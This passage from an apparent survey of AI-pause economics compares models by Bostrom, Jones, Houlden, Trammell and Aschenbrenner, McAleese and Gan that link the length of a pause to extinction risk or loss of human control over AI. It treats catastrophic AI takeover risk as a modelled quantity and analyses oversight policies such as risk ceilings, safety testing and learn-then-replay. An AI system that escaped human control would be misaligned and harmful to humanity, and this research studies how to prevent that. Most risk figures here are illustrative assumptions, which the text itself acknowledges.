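This section has so far treated the rate of safety research as constant. In Bostrom's more elaborate model, the rate depends on whether the dangerous system exists yet. Phase 1 is the time before anyone can build it. Phase 2 begins when the system is ready and lasts until its developers deploy it widely. A pause in this model means deliberately extending Phase 2.

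Bostrom assumes that risk falls by 5 or 10 percent a year in Phase 1, before the system exists. Once it exists, risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 0.3 years, partly because the system can help with the research. The annual rate then drops to 25 percent for one year, 5 or 10 percent for the next five years, and 2 percent after that. Under these assumptions, risk falls by about 30 percent in the first 0.3 years and by almost half in the first 1.3 years.

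If the system is available now and its launch risk is 5 percent, the best pause is 3.6 months, which lowers the risk by 1.5 percentage points to 3.5 percent. If the launch risk is 20 percent, the best pause is 1.3 years, which lowers the risk by about 9.5 points to about 10.5 percent. If the launch risk is 50 percent and the third stage of research is the slower one, the best pause is also 1.3 years, which lowers the risk by 24 points to 26 percent.

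The lengths of these pauses depend largely on how long Bostrom assumed each stage of research would last. His main table covers 56 combinations of starting risk and scenario, and in 44 of them some pause is best. In 32 of those 44, the pause ends exactly when a slower stage of research begins, after 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years. If the burst of rapid progress lasted three years, the best pauses would be longer.

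The result that a late pause is better also follows from the model's assumptions. From a risk of 20 percent, the first 3.6 months of Phase 2 remove about 6 percentage points. The same 3.6 months in Phase 1, at 5 percent a year, would remove 0.3 points. Researchers plausibly learn faster from the actual system, but Bostrom chose the twentyfold difference for illustration.

Gan derives a condition for choosing between an earlier and a later pause of the same length, assuming the same path of development afterward. Stronger models can make safety research more productive during a later pause, and the knowledge gained has less time to become outdated as systems change. But an earlier pause protects more of the development that follows, and a later one leaves models that are more dangerous running during the pause. The comparison leaves out delays in using new models for research, contributions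 of safety work to capabilities, and learning that comes simply with time.

In a further version, Bostrom lets the decision-maker shorten Phase 1 as well. Many of the best launch dates then come earlier than they would have by default. With a starting risk of 20 percent, five years until the system is available, and a 10 percent yearly fall in risk until then, the best plan is to skip the five years, if that were possible, and pause for 1.3 years once the system exists. Bostrom calls this policy "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

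The accelerated plan ends in a launch with an extinction risk of about 10.5 percent. The risk is about 8.2 percent if the five years run in full and a 3.6-month pause follows, which is the best pause on the default schedule. In the model, arriving four years sooner outweighs the extra 2.2 percentage points of risk because fewer people die of other causes first.

The death rate might change too. If medicine lowered it to the level of healthy 20-year-olds as soon as Phase 2 began, the best pause for a starting risk of 50 percent would grow from 1.3 years to 6.3 years, or to almost 15 years with a discount rate of 1.5 percent. If new weapons or wars doubled the death rate, the best pause for a starting risk of 20 percent would shrink from 1.3 years to less than 7 months.

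Bostrom's final model adds safety tests. The decision-maker considers initial risks of 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 and 99 percent equally likely. A test takes place each time research removes another fifth of the initial risk, and a system with a 30 percent chance of causing extinction fails it 30 percent of the time. The best policy is then to decide when to launch based on the test results instead of fixing a date in advance, much like the conditional pause that Shah preferred in 2023.

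Testing improves the policy by the model's measure in all eight scenarios, but it does not always make the launch safer. In one scenario, it lengthens the average wait from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 percent. In another, it shortens the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the risk from 15.4 to 16.9 percent, because good results lead to earlier launches.

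### Whose survival sets the cost of delay

Bostrom cites an earlier, simpler timing model, D. J. Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021). It weighs the danger of launching superintelligence against the other threats to humanity's survival that build up during the wait. The best time to launch is when the proportional improvement in safety equals the background hazard. This is the same break-even condition as before, except that m is now the yearly chance that humanity dies out from some other cause and does not include ordinary deaths.

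This greatly affects how long one should wait. If the background hazard is 0.1 percent a year and the launch risk is 20 percent, another year of waiting is worthwhile if it cuts the launch risk by more than 0.08 percentage points. If the launch risk falls at a continuous rate of 10 percent a year, the best time to launch is when it reaches about 1 percent. In Bostrom's life-years model, nearly the same rate of progress leads to a launch when the risk is still almost 19 percent. In Binder's model, waiting forever is a mistake as long as the background hazard never goes away and a launch has some chance of success. But a government that feared its own destruction more than humanity's would use a higher background hazard, m, in the formula and launch sooner than is best for everyone else.

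An older paper of Bostrom's, *Astronomical Waste* (2003), goes much further in the same direction. It gives equal weight to everyone who might ever live. The stars and galaxies that could support future people will last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades wastes a tiny fraction of their potential, while extinction wastes all of it. On this view, reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years. If the loss is spread evenly over that time, each year of delay loses about one billionth of the value of the future.

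The four ways of counting differ only in m, and the last column follows from the simplified break-even condition.

| What a year of delay costs | m | Fall in risk needed per year, at 20% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths at Bostrom's constant 2.5% | 2.5% | 2 points |
| Deaths at about the present world rate | 1% | 0.8 points |
| A 0.1% chance of extinction from other causes | 0.1% | 0.08 points |
| Lost time for all future people | about 0.0000001% | less than a ten-millionth of a point |

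Two people could agree that a one-year pause would lower the risk from 20 percent to 19.5 percent and still disagree about whether to have one, because the pause would fail the test in the first two rows and pass it in the last two. So a person's support for a pause is poor evidence of how much they expect it to reduce risk.

### Objections to counting only the living

Most of the criticism of the 2026 paper concerns its moral starting point. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit pointed out that even people alive now want more than long and pleasant lives for themselves. They also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Another commenter argued that earlier generations using the paper's reasoning would have staked humanity's survival on very slim chances of immortality.

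Bostrom answered that he treats the person-affecting view as only one part of a more complicated ethical view, and wanted to see what follows from it. He thinks some people's wish to wait for their grandchildren's sake might roughly cancel out other people's wish to hurry for their parents' sake. He also thinks that governments behave more as if they cared about existing citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. His critic replied that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction. Bostrom had planned a second analysis, aimed at minimizing existential risk, but set it aside and wrote that it might never get done.

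Häggström considers a different defense, that people are confused about what they want and would agree with the model if they thought clearly. He calls this paternalism, and he rejects paternalism that offers people radical life extension in exchange for a 95 percent chance that everyone dies.

One of the commenters kept Bostrom's life-years model but assumed that people would give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a starting risk of 20 percent that falls by 10 percent a year, the optimal delay grows from 8 months to 11 years. Life expectancy drops from 1,120 years to 1,008, and by the model's formula the risk at launch is about 6 percent instead of almost 19. Every delay in the main table becomes at least four years. If people would give up half their life expectancy, every delay becomes at least 28 years. The case for launching soon therefore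 depends on people giving future generations almost no weight, a much stronger assumption than that they care more about themselves.

### Who gains and who dies

The models use average life expectancy, which doesn't show who receives the extra years. One commenter asked what would happen if only billionaires lived to 1,400. Bostrom leaves that question outside his paper, but a rough answer can be calculated from his first model. If a tenth of the population gained the longer lifespan and everyone else kept their 40 years, the average would be 176 years and the highest tolerable risk would fall from 97 to 77 percent. If only one person in a hundred gained it, the highest tolerable risk would be 25 percent. So the benefits could be quite unequal without reversing the result, though the people who gained nothing would have run the same risk of death as those who gained the extra years.

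Another reader noticed that Bostrom lets the launch risk stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. Under the first model, a 97 percent chance of killing everyone is then equivalent to certainly killing 97 percent of people so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. The reader thought most people would be horrified by the certain killing, and that risking everyone was worse because it would probably leave nobody to rebuild. Bostrom replied that the simple model ignores distribution and that there may be moral reasons to treat deliberate killing differently from allowing technology to advance. He added that some people object to unequal outcomes even when everyone had the same chance.

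Delay is also riskier for some people than for others. To justify waiting a year, someone with a 10 percent chance of dying this year needs a reduction in AI risk ten times as large as someone with a 1 percent chance. Bostrom concludes that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want an earlier launch than the young and comfortable. Giving extra weight to the worst-off would therefore favor launching sooner. The view that a life is more or less complete at about 70 would instead favor the young and a longer delay, but Bostrom argues that people hold this view mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness.

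Some commenters feared outcomes worse than death, such as a small group using an obedient superintelligence to rule everyone else forever. Another commenter replied that there would be no economic reason to enslave people once machines did all work better than they could. The models leave out such outcomes, since they assume a launch ends either in long life or in extinction. Including them would lower the highest risk at which launching is worthwhile.

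### Other ways to live longer

If people could live much longer without superintelligence, there would be less reason to hurry. Critics mentioned ordinary medical research and cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. Bostrom agrees that progress in either would lengthen the best delay. He sees a somewhat decent chance that current cryonics methods already preserve people well enough, but notes that hardly anyone uses them. He thinks longevity medicine would be more popular, but its progress has been slow.

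One critic replied that the paper examines what would happen if death rates fell but never estimates how likely that is. This matters because halving the death rate, m, halves the reduction in risk needed to justify a year of waiting. Bostrom suggested that AI might speed up longevity research before it reached full superintelligence, and saw this as another reason for any pause to come as late as possible. That argument would favor pausing just before superintelligence, while medical research continues, over pausing today.

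Several readers also called the figure of 1,400 years arbitrary. It matters a good deal for the choice between launching now and never, but very little for the timing. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, replacing 1,400 years with a million shortens the best delay from 9.4 years to 9.1. The timing depends on the chance of dying before the launch compared with the chance of dying in it, and the length of life gained affects neither.

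Bostrom does not use these models to argue for a particular policy, partly because a badly run pause could do more harm than good. The models assume that someone can choose the launch date and that safety research continues at full speed until then.

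## Economic models that weigh growth and other dangers against delay

Economists who write about AI risk have mostly asked how much of it society should accept in return for faster growth, or how much society should pay to reduce it. Their models are more detailed than Bostrom's about what extra income is worth to people who are already fairly rich. Some also include the dangers from other technologies, which continue while AI is delayed. Most of these models don't include a pause, and in those that do, its effect on the danger from AI is usually an assumption.

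### How much risk is growth worth?

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that raises economic growth to 10 percent a year but has a constant yearly chance of killing everyone. Society chooses how many years, T, to use it before switching it off for good. If growth is g and the yearly risk is δ, consumption per person rises by a factor of exp(gT) and humanity survives with probability exp(−δT). The best policy is to keep using the AI until

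v(c) = g/δ

where v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States it is about 6, because policymakers value a year of life at around $250,000 and the average person consumes about $40,000. The value rises as people get richer, since each extra dollar matters less to them and they have more to lose by dying.

How quickly the value of a year of life rises depends on γ, which measures how fast extra consumption loses its value. At a yearly risk of 1 percent, g/δ is 10, so society should use the AI until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. If γ is 1, that takes 40 years, and people end up 55 times richer but face a 33 percent chance of extinction over that period. If γ is 2, it takes 4.5 years, consumption rises 57 percent, and the chance of extinction is 4 percent. At a yearly risk of 2 percent, g/δ is 5, which is below the current value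 of 6, so society should never switch the AI on. Jones calls the risk figures of 1 and 2 percent "completely made up".

Jones also considers an AI that society either adopts permanently or never adopts, with a one-time risk of extinction at adoption. The table gives the highest risk worth taking if the alternative is 2 percent annual growth without the AI.

| How fast extra consumption loses value | Growth of 10% a year | The same, and death rates halve | Infinite consumption at once | The same, and death rates halve |
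|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly (γ = 1.01) | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| Faster (γ = 2) | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| Faster still (γ = 3) | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk, because there is a limit to how good consumption can make a life. The model puts no such limit on the value of longer lives. Longer lives also offset the risk directly, since both affect whether people live or die. Halving the death rate therefore raises the tolerable risk to more than a quarter.

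Giving more weight to the future can either lower or raise the tolerable risk in Jones's model. With γ at 2, a lower discount rate reduces the tolerable risk for infinite consumption from 7.1 to 3.1 percent. If the AI also halves death rates, the lower discount rate raises the tolerable risk from 30.4 to 91.2 percent, because a great many future people would live longer.

Jones's model does not estimate how much a delay of a given length would reduce the risk from AI. Jones acknowledges that investment in safety may lower the risk, and that it may be best to wait until it does. The thresholds show at most how far the risk would have to fall before adopting AI is better than never adopting it. With γ at 2 and no change in death rates, a 10 percent risk would have to fall by about half, and waiting longer might still be better than adopting AI at that point.

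### What spending can buy

A later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025), takes the arrival of AI as given. It starts from the 2020 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of a year's output in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. US agencies value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. Even people who care nothing for later generations should therefore be willing to pay a lot for safety, provided that the spending reduces the risk.

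The model represents how well it works with the formula

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀ × exp(−αx)

where x is spending, δ₀ is the risk of extinction with no spending, φ is the share of the risk that money can remove, and α is how effectively money removes it. In the main case, δ₀ is 1 percent over ten years and φ is one half. Jones sets α so that spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent.

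Jones then ran ten million simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, but it was zero in about a third of the runs, mostly those in which the risk was small and money did little to reduce it. Jones let the share of the risk that spending could remove range from 0 to 100 percent, and the portion of that share that spending a year's GDP would remove range from 0 to 99 percent, with every value equally likely. Ranges this wide reflect how little is known about how well safety spending works, so the 8.1 percent average is uncertain too.

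Jones studies the budget and assumes the effect of the spending instead of estimating it, so his formula does not provide an independent estimate of the effect of delay. If the danger came after eleven years instead of ten, and society spent the same 15.8 percent in the additional year, the remaining risk would fall from 0.67 to 0.65 percent under the formula, but that reduction of 0.02 percentage points follows from the assumed value of α. The formula also treats an extra year only as extra money. A pause might help in other ways, such as giving researchers time to learn from one experiment before they design the next. It might also help less than the formula implies if the useful research needs models that do not exist yet.

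### Adding a pause to Jones's model

Tom Houlden's 2024 EA Forum post, *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, extends the earlier of Jones's papers with a model in which the economy grows by 2 percent a year when the AI is off, and society can delay deploying the AI so that it can be made safer.

Growth without AI matters even when there is no pause. Jones's model assumes that switching off the AI ends growth forever, which makes the AI look more valuable than it is. With γ close to 1, 10 percent growth under AI and a 1 percent yearly risk, the best period of AI use under Jones's rule is 37 years. In one of Houlden's cases, where the economy can grow without AI, that period falls to 15 years, and the total risk that society should accept falls from about 31 percent to 14 percent.

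To add the pause, let P be its length, T the time society then uses the AI, and ρ the rate at which it discounts the future. Houlden's description amounts to choosing T to maximize

W = ∫(0 to P) e^(−ρt) u(c) dt + ∫(P to P+T) e^(−ρt − δ(t−P)) u(c) dt + e^(−δT) ∫(P+T to ∞) e^(−ρt) u(c) dt

Here u(c) is the value people get from consumption at each moment. The three integrals cover the pause, the years of AI use and everything afterward. Consumption grows by 2 percent a year during the pause and after the years of AI use, and by 30 percent a year while the AI is on. The chance of surviving the AI multiplies everything after it.

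Houlden assumes that six months of safety work lowers the yearly risk, δ, from 1 percent to either 0.95 or 0.9 percent. After such a pause, the best plan always includes a longer period of AI use, because each year of use is safer. The longer use weakens the pause's effect on total risk and can cancel it.

With γ = 2 and a discount rate of 2 percent, the formula gives 2.4 years of AI use and a total risk of 2.40 percent if there is no pause. If a six-month pause cut the yearly risk to 0.9 percent, using the AI for the same 2.4 years would bring the total risk down to 2.16 percent. But the best plan would then be to use it for 2.7 years, for a total risk of 2.43 percent, slightly higher than without the pause. Society would take the whole benefit of the safety research as growth rather than as lower risk.

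This makes Houlden's model an awkward source of estimates of risk reduction. In the model, a pause can be worthwhile even if the probability of catastrophe stays the same. In the case above, the formula gives a gain of about 0.2 percent of the total value of the future. Houlden's own calculations are less favorable, and in them a six-month pause is worthwhile only if extra consumption loses its value slowly. The largest gain is 3.27 percent, and some losses are around 0.4 percent.

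Houlden also lets society choose the length of the pause, with the yearly risk falling as

δ(P) = δ₀ × exp(−kP)

If k is 10 percent, a pause of 5 years lowers the yearly risk from 1 percent to 0.6 percent, and a pause of 13 years lowers it to 0.27 percent. The original results favored a pause in only a few cases. In August 2025, Houlden reported that an error had made the code stop at local optima, and that the corrected code finds worthwhile pauses missing from the published table. The optimal lengths in that table are therefore unreliable. The rate k is still an assumption after the correction.

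### When faster progress is safer

Trammell and Aschenbrenner study human extinction, or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare, from any human-made cause. In their simplest model, the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, A. Some levels are dangerous, perhaps because many people can engineer a virus and nobody can yet make a vaccine quickly. Others are safer. The cumulative hazard over all of history to come is

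H = ∫ [δ(A) / speed(A)] dA

where δ(A) is the hazard rate at each level and speed(A) is how fast technology passes through it. Moving faster means less time at every dangerous level, so H falls. Halting technology for a year does the reverse, and adds a full year of the present hazard while removing nothing later. In this model, the effect of delay is a derived result, and delay never helps.

The derivation holds only if the hazard rate eventually falls toward zero, and quickly enough for the cumulative hazard to be finite. Otherwise, a catastrophe is certain at any speed of growth. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that wealth makes this fall likely. As people get richer, they value additional consumption less and their own survival more, so a sensible government gives up more consumption for safety. The hazard rate first rises with technology and later declines, in the shape economists call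 a Kuznets curve. Faster growth brings the safe period closer. It can also make the present safer, because a government that expects a better future has more reason to protect it.

That argument depends on governments responding to danger roughly as they should. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of Aschenbrenner's 2019 draft, one commenter objected that fear of rivals can drive spending on war and dangerous technology no matter how rich countries become. AI developers who believe they are in a race might behave the same way. Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves accept that sufficiently extreme policy failures could make acceleration dangerous.

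Their result also requires everything that affects the hazard to speed up together. They give a counterexample in which technology makes the world more dangerous while protective measures improve on a fixed schedule:

hazard rate = A(t) / (1 + t)²

If A grows as (1 + t)^0.5, the cumulative hazard is 2 and humanity has about a 14 percent chance of surviving forever. If A grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the cumulative hazard is infinite and the chance is zero. People who want to pause AI generally believe our world resembles the second case, in that capability can accelerate and safety research cannot keep up. Pausing capability research while safety research continues is nearly the opposite of the across-the-board slowdown that Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn against. They note that holding back particular dangerous technologies while supporting protective ones may well lower risk more than changing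 the speed of all research.

Finally, the result concerns state risk. Bringing dangerous experiments forward does not change step risk unless haste makes them more dangerous, though avoiding the most advanced experiments altogether can lower it. In the December 2025 version of the paper, in a passage that 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes, Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that faster growth raises step risk if the hazard rate rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation. The best speed then balances time spent among existing dangers against the danger of rushing into new ones. They conclude that this speed is typically above zero and could easily be high.

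2PM, a business commentary, treats the paper as a case against technological pauses in general and argues that slowing down usually makes a civilizational failure more likely. That follows for a permanent halt to all technology. Whether it holds for a one-year pause in developing more capable AI depends on how much safety research achieves in that year, which the basic model leaves out. Gan's formula includes that progress, so a pause can reduce the total risk under his formula.

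### Setting a year of AI safety against a year of everything else

Trammell and Aschenbrenner do not estimate the current hazard from other sources. McAleese borrows figures from the philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice* and compares them with the guess that AI risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 1 percentage point a year.

The dangers that build up steadily are small. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe over a century at 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war, for climate change and for other environmental damage, and at 1 in 10,000 each for natural pandemics and for all other natural causes. Together these add up to about 0.003 percent a year. McAleese calculates that, on those figures alone, the world could delay superintelligence for 1,000 years without accumulating much risk.

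Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe over the century at 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 from unforeseen human-made dangers, and 1 in 50 from other human-made dangers. The combined chance is about 8 percent, close to his 10 percent for AI. The best argument for hurrying is that an aligned superintelligence might protect people from all of these dangers, so it would be better to face AI first and the rest with its help.

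If the 8 percent risk from other sources is spread evenly over the century, and a superintelligence that does not cause a catastrophe would end every other danger, then each year of delay carries a risk of about 0.09 percent from those sources.

| Delay | Risk from AI | Risk from other sources during the delay | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 1 year | 49% | 0.09% | 49.0% |
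| 10 years | 40% | 0.9% | 40.5% |
| 30 years | 20% | 2.7% | 22.2% |
| 50 years | 0% | 4.5% | 4.5% |

A one-year delay lowers the total risk by about 0.95 percentage points, so the other dangers offset only a twentieth of the benefit. The assumption that those dangers are spread evenly over time matters fairly little. If the whole 8 percent fell within a ten-year delay, the total would be about 45 percent, still below 50. Delay would raise the total only if the whole 8 percent fell within a delay of about four years or less. With a one-year delay, for example, the total would be 53 percent.

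The rate of safety progress matters much more. From a starting risk of 50 percent, delay raises total risk if a year of alignment research removes less than about 0.05 percentage points. McAleese's guess is about one point a year, roughly twenty times that threshold, which leaves a lot of room for error, but there is little evidence for it. McAleese expected diminishing returns to slow the research, and more researchers and more relevant AI systems to speed it up, and assumed that the combined effect would be roughly linear progress. At one point a year, the research would eliminate the risk in 50 years, which McAleese thought reasonable.

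A year's delay yields a smaller net gain if AI risk starts lower. If that risk is 10 percent, as Ord estimated, and a year of research removes the same one-fiftieth of it, AI risk falls by 0.2 percentage points. Other dangers add about 0.08 points, leaving a net gain of 0.12 points. McAleese derives the balance between the two kinds of danger but assumes the effect of delay on AI risk, and that assumption determines nearly all of the result.

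McAleese does not recommend waiting for centuries, because if alignment research has diminishing returns, each further year of delay will eventually remove less risk than other technologies add. Slowing the most dangerous of those technologies as well would postpone that point, but it would need far more international cooperation than pausing AI alone.

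## Simulations of a pause while AI automates AI research

McAleese's comparison depended mainly on a guess about how much a year of alignment research reduces the danger. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, wrote a group of papers in late 2026 that also depend mainly on this unknown, but use a far more detailed model. They simulate, month by month, the period in which AI takes over AI research, and give the most explicit published link between the length of a pause and the probability of catastrophe.

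### Compute, capability and safety knowledge

The main model simulates one frontier laboratory through the takeoff period, which runs from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Catastrophe means an irreversible loss of human control over AI. At full speed, the takeoff period lasts 18 months and the risk of catastrophe is 75 percent. Gan takes both figures, which are judgments, from the AI Futures Project's worked example.

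The laboratory's compute doubles every six months. At full speed, half of it goes to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. Capability, F, rises from 0 to 1 over the takeoff period at the rate

speed = φ(F) × √(compute in capability research)

Development speed grows with the square root of research compute, so four times as much compute only doubles the speed. The factor φ(F) is the speedup from AI doing AI research, and it grows tenfold from start to end. Research compute also grows eightfold over the 18 months. Together, these changes make development about 28 times as fast at the end as at the start. The laboratory takes 15 months to cover the first half of the capability range and 3 months to cover the second.

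Safety knowledge, S, grows each month by

0.0861 × [0.5 + 0.5 × √(safety share / 5%)]

Half of a laboratory's usual learning about safety needs no dedicated compute, because it comes from studying the models the laboratory already runs. The other half comes from dedicated compute, with diminishing returns, so a laboratory that put all its compute into safety research, twenty times the usual share, would learn only 2.74 times as fast. The formula assumes that growth in compute and better AI speed up capability research but not safety research. Gan relaxes that assumption in some variants.

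Knowledge multiplies both state hazard and step hazard by exp(−S). At full speed, the two kinds contribute equally to the cumulative hazard, and three quarters of the total falls in the second half of the capability range, which takes only the last three months. The hazard rate rises from 0.0047 to 1.2 per month. The risk of catastrophe is about 29 percent over the first 15 months and, if none occurs by then, about 65 percent over the remaining three.

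### From months of pause to probability

The rate of 0.0861 amounts to the 8.3 percent monthly cut in hazard that Gan chose to match the AI Futures Project's judgment of a 40 percent risk, so the 40 percent is an input to the model and not a finding. The fit assumes that the laboratory pauses for 12 months at the very start, keeps safety research at its usual share, and then develops AI at the original pace. The equation behind the fit also gives the cumulative hazard for a pause of any other length, d, in months:

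H = 1.386 × exp(−md) + 0.00235 × [1 − exp(−md)] / m

Here 1.386 is the cumulative hazard at full speed, m is the knowledge that one month of the pause adds, and 0.00235 is the monthly hazard of running the initial models. The value of m depends on how the laboratory uses the compute freed from capability research. It is 0.043 if all compute goes to serving customers, 0.086 if safety research keeps its usual share, and 0.186 if the freed compute goes to safety research.

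| Length of the pause | All compute to customers | Usual safety research | Freed compute to safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 1 month | 74% | 72% | 68% |
| 3 months | 71% | 66% | 55% |
| 6 months | 66% | 57% | 37% |
| 12 months | 57% | 40% | 15% |
| 24 months | 41% | 18% | 3% |

Gan reports the 40 and 15 percent figures, and the others follow from the equation. A six-month pause could reduce catastrophic risk by 9 to 38 percentage points, depending only on how the laboratory uses its chips.

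Every number below the first row depends on that one judgment of 40 percent, and there are two reasons to doubt how the simulation uses it. First, the judgment was about a cap on risk, not a pause. Second, when Gan simulates a cap, the risk falls only to 64.5 percent, far above 40 percent. In that simulation, the laboratory slows down just enough to stay within the limit and moves the freed compute to safety research. The total delay is the same 12 months, but the cap doesn't slow the laboratory until month 13, so most of the delay comes when the existing models are already dangerous to run. Other ways of complying with a cap may reduce the risk further.

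The judgment may also rest on the assumption that companies would put extra compute into safety. If so, the fit should use the last column of the table instead of the middle one, which would make the usual monthly rate about 0.04. The 12-month pause that leaves a 15 percent risk in the table would then leave a 40 percent risk. The model provides no basis for choosing between the two readings.

### Resuming with more compute

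The table assumes that the laboratory returns to its original pace after the pause, even though its compute quadruples during a year-long pause. If the laboratory instead puts half of its compute into capability research again, it makes up some of the lost time, and a 12-month pause at the start delays the end of the takeoff period by only 5.2 months.

If the laboratory catches up after a pause by developing faster, the pause reduces risk by less. When the freed compute goes to safety research, catching up raises the risk left by the best 12-month pause from 15 to 20 percent. When all compute serves customers instead, the best 12-month pause leaves a 63 percent risk and has to start in month 10. If that kind of pause came at the start, the laboratory would gain six months' worth of safety knowledge during the pause and 11 months' worth during the hurried development afterward. The total of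 17 months' worth is less than the 18 it would have gained without a pause.

Catching up also means the laboratory spends fewer months at each dangerous level of capability, so a pause can help a little even if safety research achieves nothing. This is an exception to the rule that waiting without learning only adds danger. With no safety progress, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk by 4.7 points, because waiting adds 0.028 to the cumulative hazard and the faster progress later removes 0.201. A pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the risk instead, by 7.7 points if it starts in month 15.

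This small gain depends on the assumption that step hazard is proportional to speed. Gan notes that if moving faster makes each step more dangerous, the catch-up could add risk, which is the usual worry about a compute overhang.

### When to pause

The value of one more month of waiting, measured in cumulative hazard, is

m × (hazard still ahead) − (hazard of standing still)

With usual safety research, the net benefit of waiting at the start is 0.0861 × 1.386 − 0.00235, or about 0.117. It shrinks as development proceeds, because there is less hazard left for new knowledge to reduce and the current model becomes more dangerous to keep running. After month 15.9, waiting another month does harm. Moving the freed compute to safety research delays that point only to month 16.7. In the main scenario, the best time for a 12-month pause is therefore at the start.

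The AI Futures Project takes nearly the opposite view. It wants most of the slowdown to come late, when going too fast is most dangerous and smarter AI systems can help with alignment and governance. To see what that would require, Gan assumes in one case that safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the takeoff period, and in another that half of the safety knowledge becomes useless as models change. Each pause in the next table lasts 12 months, with the freed compute going to safety research, and development then resumes at its original pace.

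| Productivity of safety research at the end | Knowledge that carries over | Best start | Reduction from starting at once | Reduction from the best start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | All | Month 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Three times as high | All | Month 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Same as at the start | Half | Month 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Three times as high | Half | Month 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

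Smarter research assistants justify waiting to pause only if early knowledge also loses much of its value. Even then, waiting until month 9.2 gains only 3.1 points over pausing immediately, which makes up for only a small part of the harm done by that loss of value.

By month 9.2, the laboratory in the model has covered only about 18 percent of the capability range, because progress is so slow at first. Gan's late pause therefore still comes well before the stage that worries the AI Futures Project most. With a slower takeoff of 36 months, the best start in the last row moves to month 26, and pausing then instead of immediately gains about 6 points.

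### Promising a risk ceiling and a deadline together

A government might want to promise that the hazard rate will stay below a ceiling in every month and that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months late. The second promise is meant to keep a rival country from taking the lead. The main question in Gan's paper is whether anyone can keep both promises without knowing how productive safety research is.

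The ceiling in the scenario is a combined rate of 0.0492 a month for the three companies, or at most a 4.8 percent chance of catastrophe in a month. No 12-month pause followed by ordinary safety research keeps the risk within that ceiling. To do so, an immediate pause would have to last 17.2 months under the main scenario's assumptions and 35.5 months under those in the last row of the table above.

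Under the assumptions in the last row, with the looser ceiling of 0.15 a month, a 12-month pause keeps the hazard low enough if it starts between months 13.5 and 15.8. Researchers learn too little of lasting use from an earlier pause, and a later one begins after the hazard has passed the ceiling. Starting in month 13.5 lowers the risk most, by 43.2 points, compared with 47.9 points at the best date without a ceiling. A ceiling of 0.15 is not strict, since it permits a chance of catastrophe of about 14 percent in a single month.

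The best result possible in the scenario requires a policy that Gan calls learn-then-replay. For 12 months, the laboratory puts all its compute into safety research. It then follows the full-speed development path exactly one year late. Because compute has quadrupled by then, the replay needs only an eighth of it instead of half. Safety research gets the other seven eighths, and customers get nothing until month 30.

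Learn-then-replay keeps both promises as long as safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as the fitted rate. At exactly 69 percent, the policy leaves a risk of 8 percent. The paper compares this with the 75 percent risk at full speed, but that figure is for research at the fitted rate. At 69 percent of that rate, the full-speed risk is about 88 percent under the model's equations, so the policy removes more risk than the comparison suggests. At the fitted rate, learn-then-replay leaves a risk of 2 percent.

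Customers lose all services for the first two years, but that is only 13 percent of the value of five years of services, because compute keeps growing and most of the value comes in the later years. In a milder version, learning lasts 7.5 months and customers keep 39 percent of compute during the replay. They lose 4.1 percent of the five-year value and an 8 percent risk remains, but this version works only if research productivity is at least the fitted rate.

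Below some level of productivity, no policy can keep both promises:

1. Without any safety knowledge, the state hazard of the final model would be about 57 times the ceiling, so knowledge has to halve it about 5.8 times.
2. At the fitted rate, with all compute in safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, which makes 17.2 months in total.
3. The deadline leaves 30 months, the original 18 plus 12 of delay.
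4. If research is less than 17.2/30, or 57 percent, as productive as the fitted rate, the time runs out.

The paper does not settle whether some cleverer policy would succeed when productivity is between 57 and 69 percent of the fitted rate. If half of the knowledge fails to carry over to stronger models, learn-then-replay needs about 107 percent of the fitted rate, so it would fail even at the fitted rate.

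A strict ceiling can also increase risk. When research is half as productive as the fitted rate, the ceiling forces the laboratory to use 25 months of delay instead of 12. If the models' danger is set so that full speed still carries a 75 percent risk, the ceiling raises total risk by 6.6 points, because a low hazard over many extra months adds up to more than a high hazard over a few. If the models are instead as dangerous as in the main scenario, the weaker research raises the full-speed risk to 93.5 percent, and the ceiling lowers it by 5.4 points.

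### How much of the benefit comes from delay

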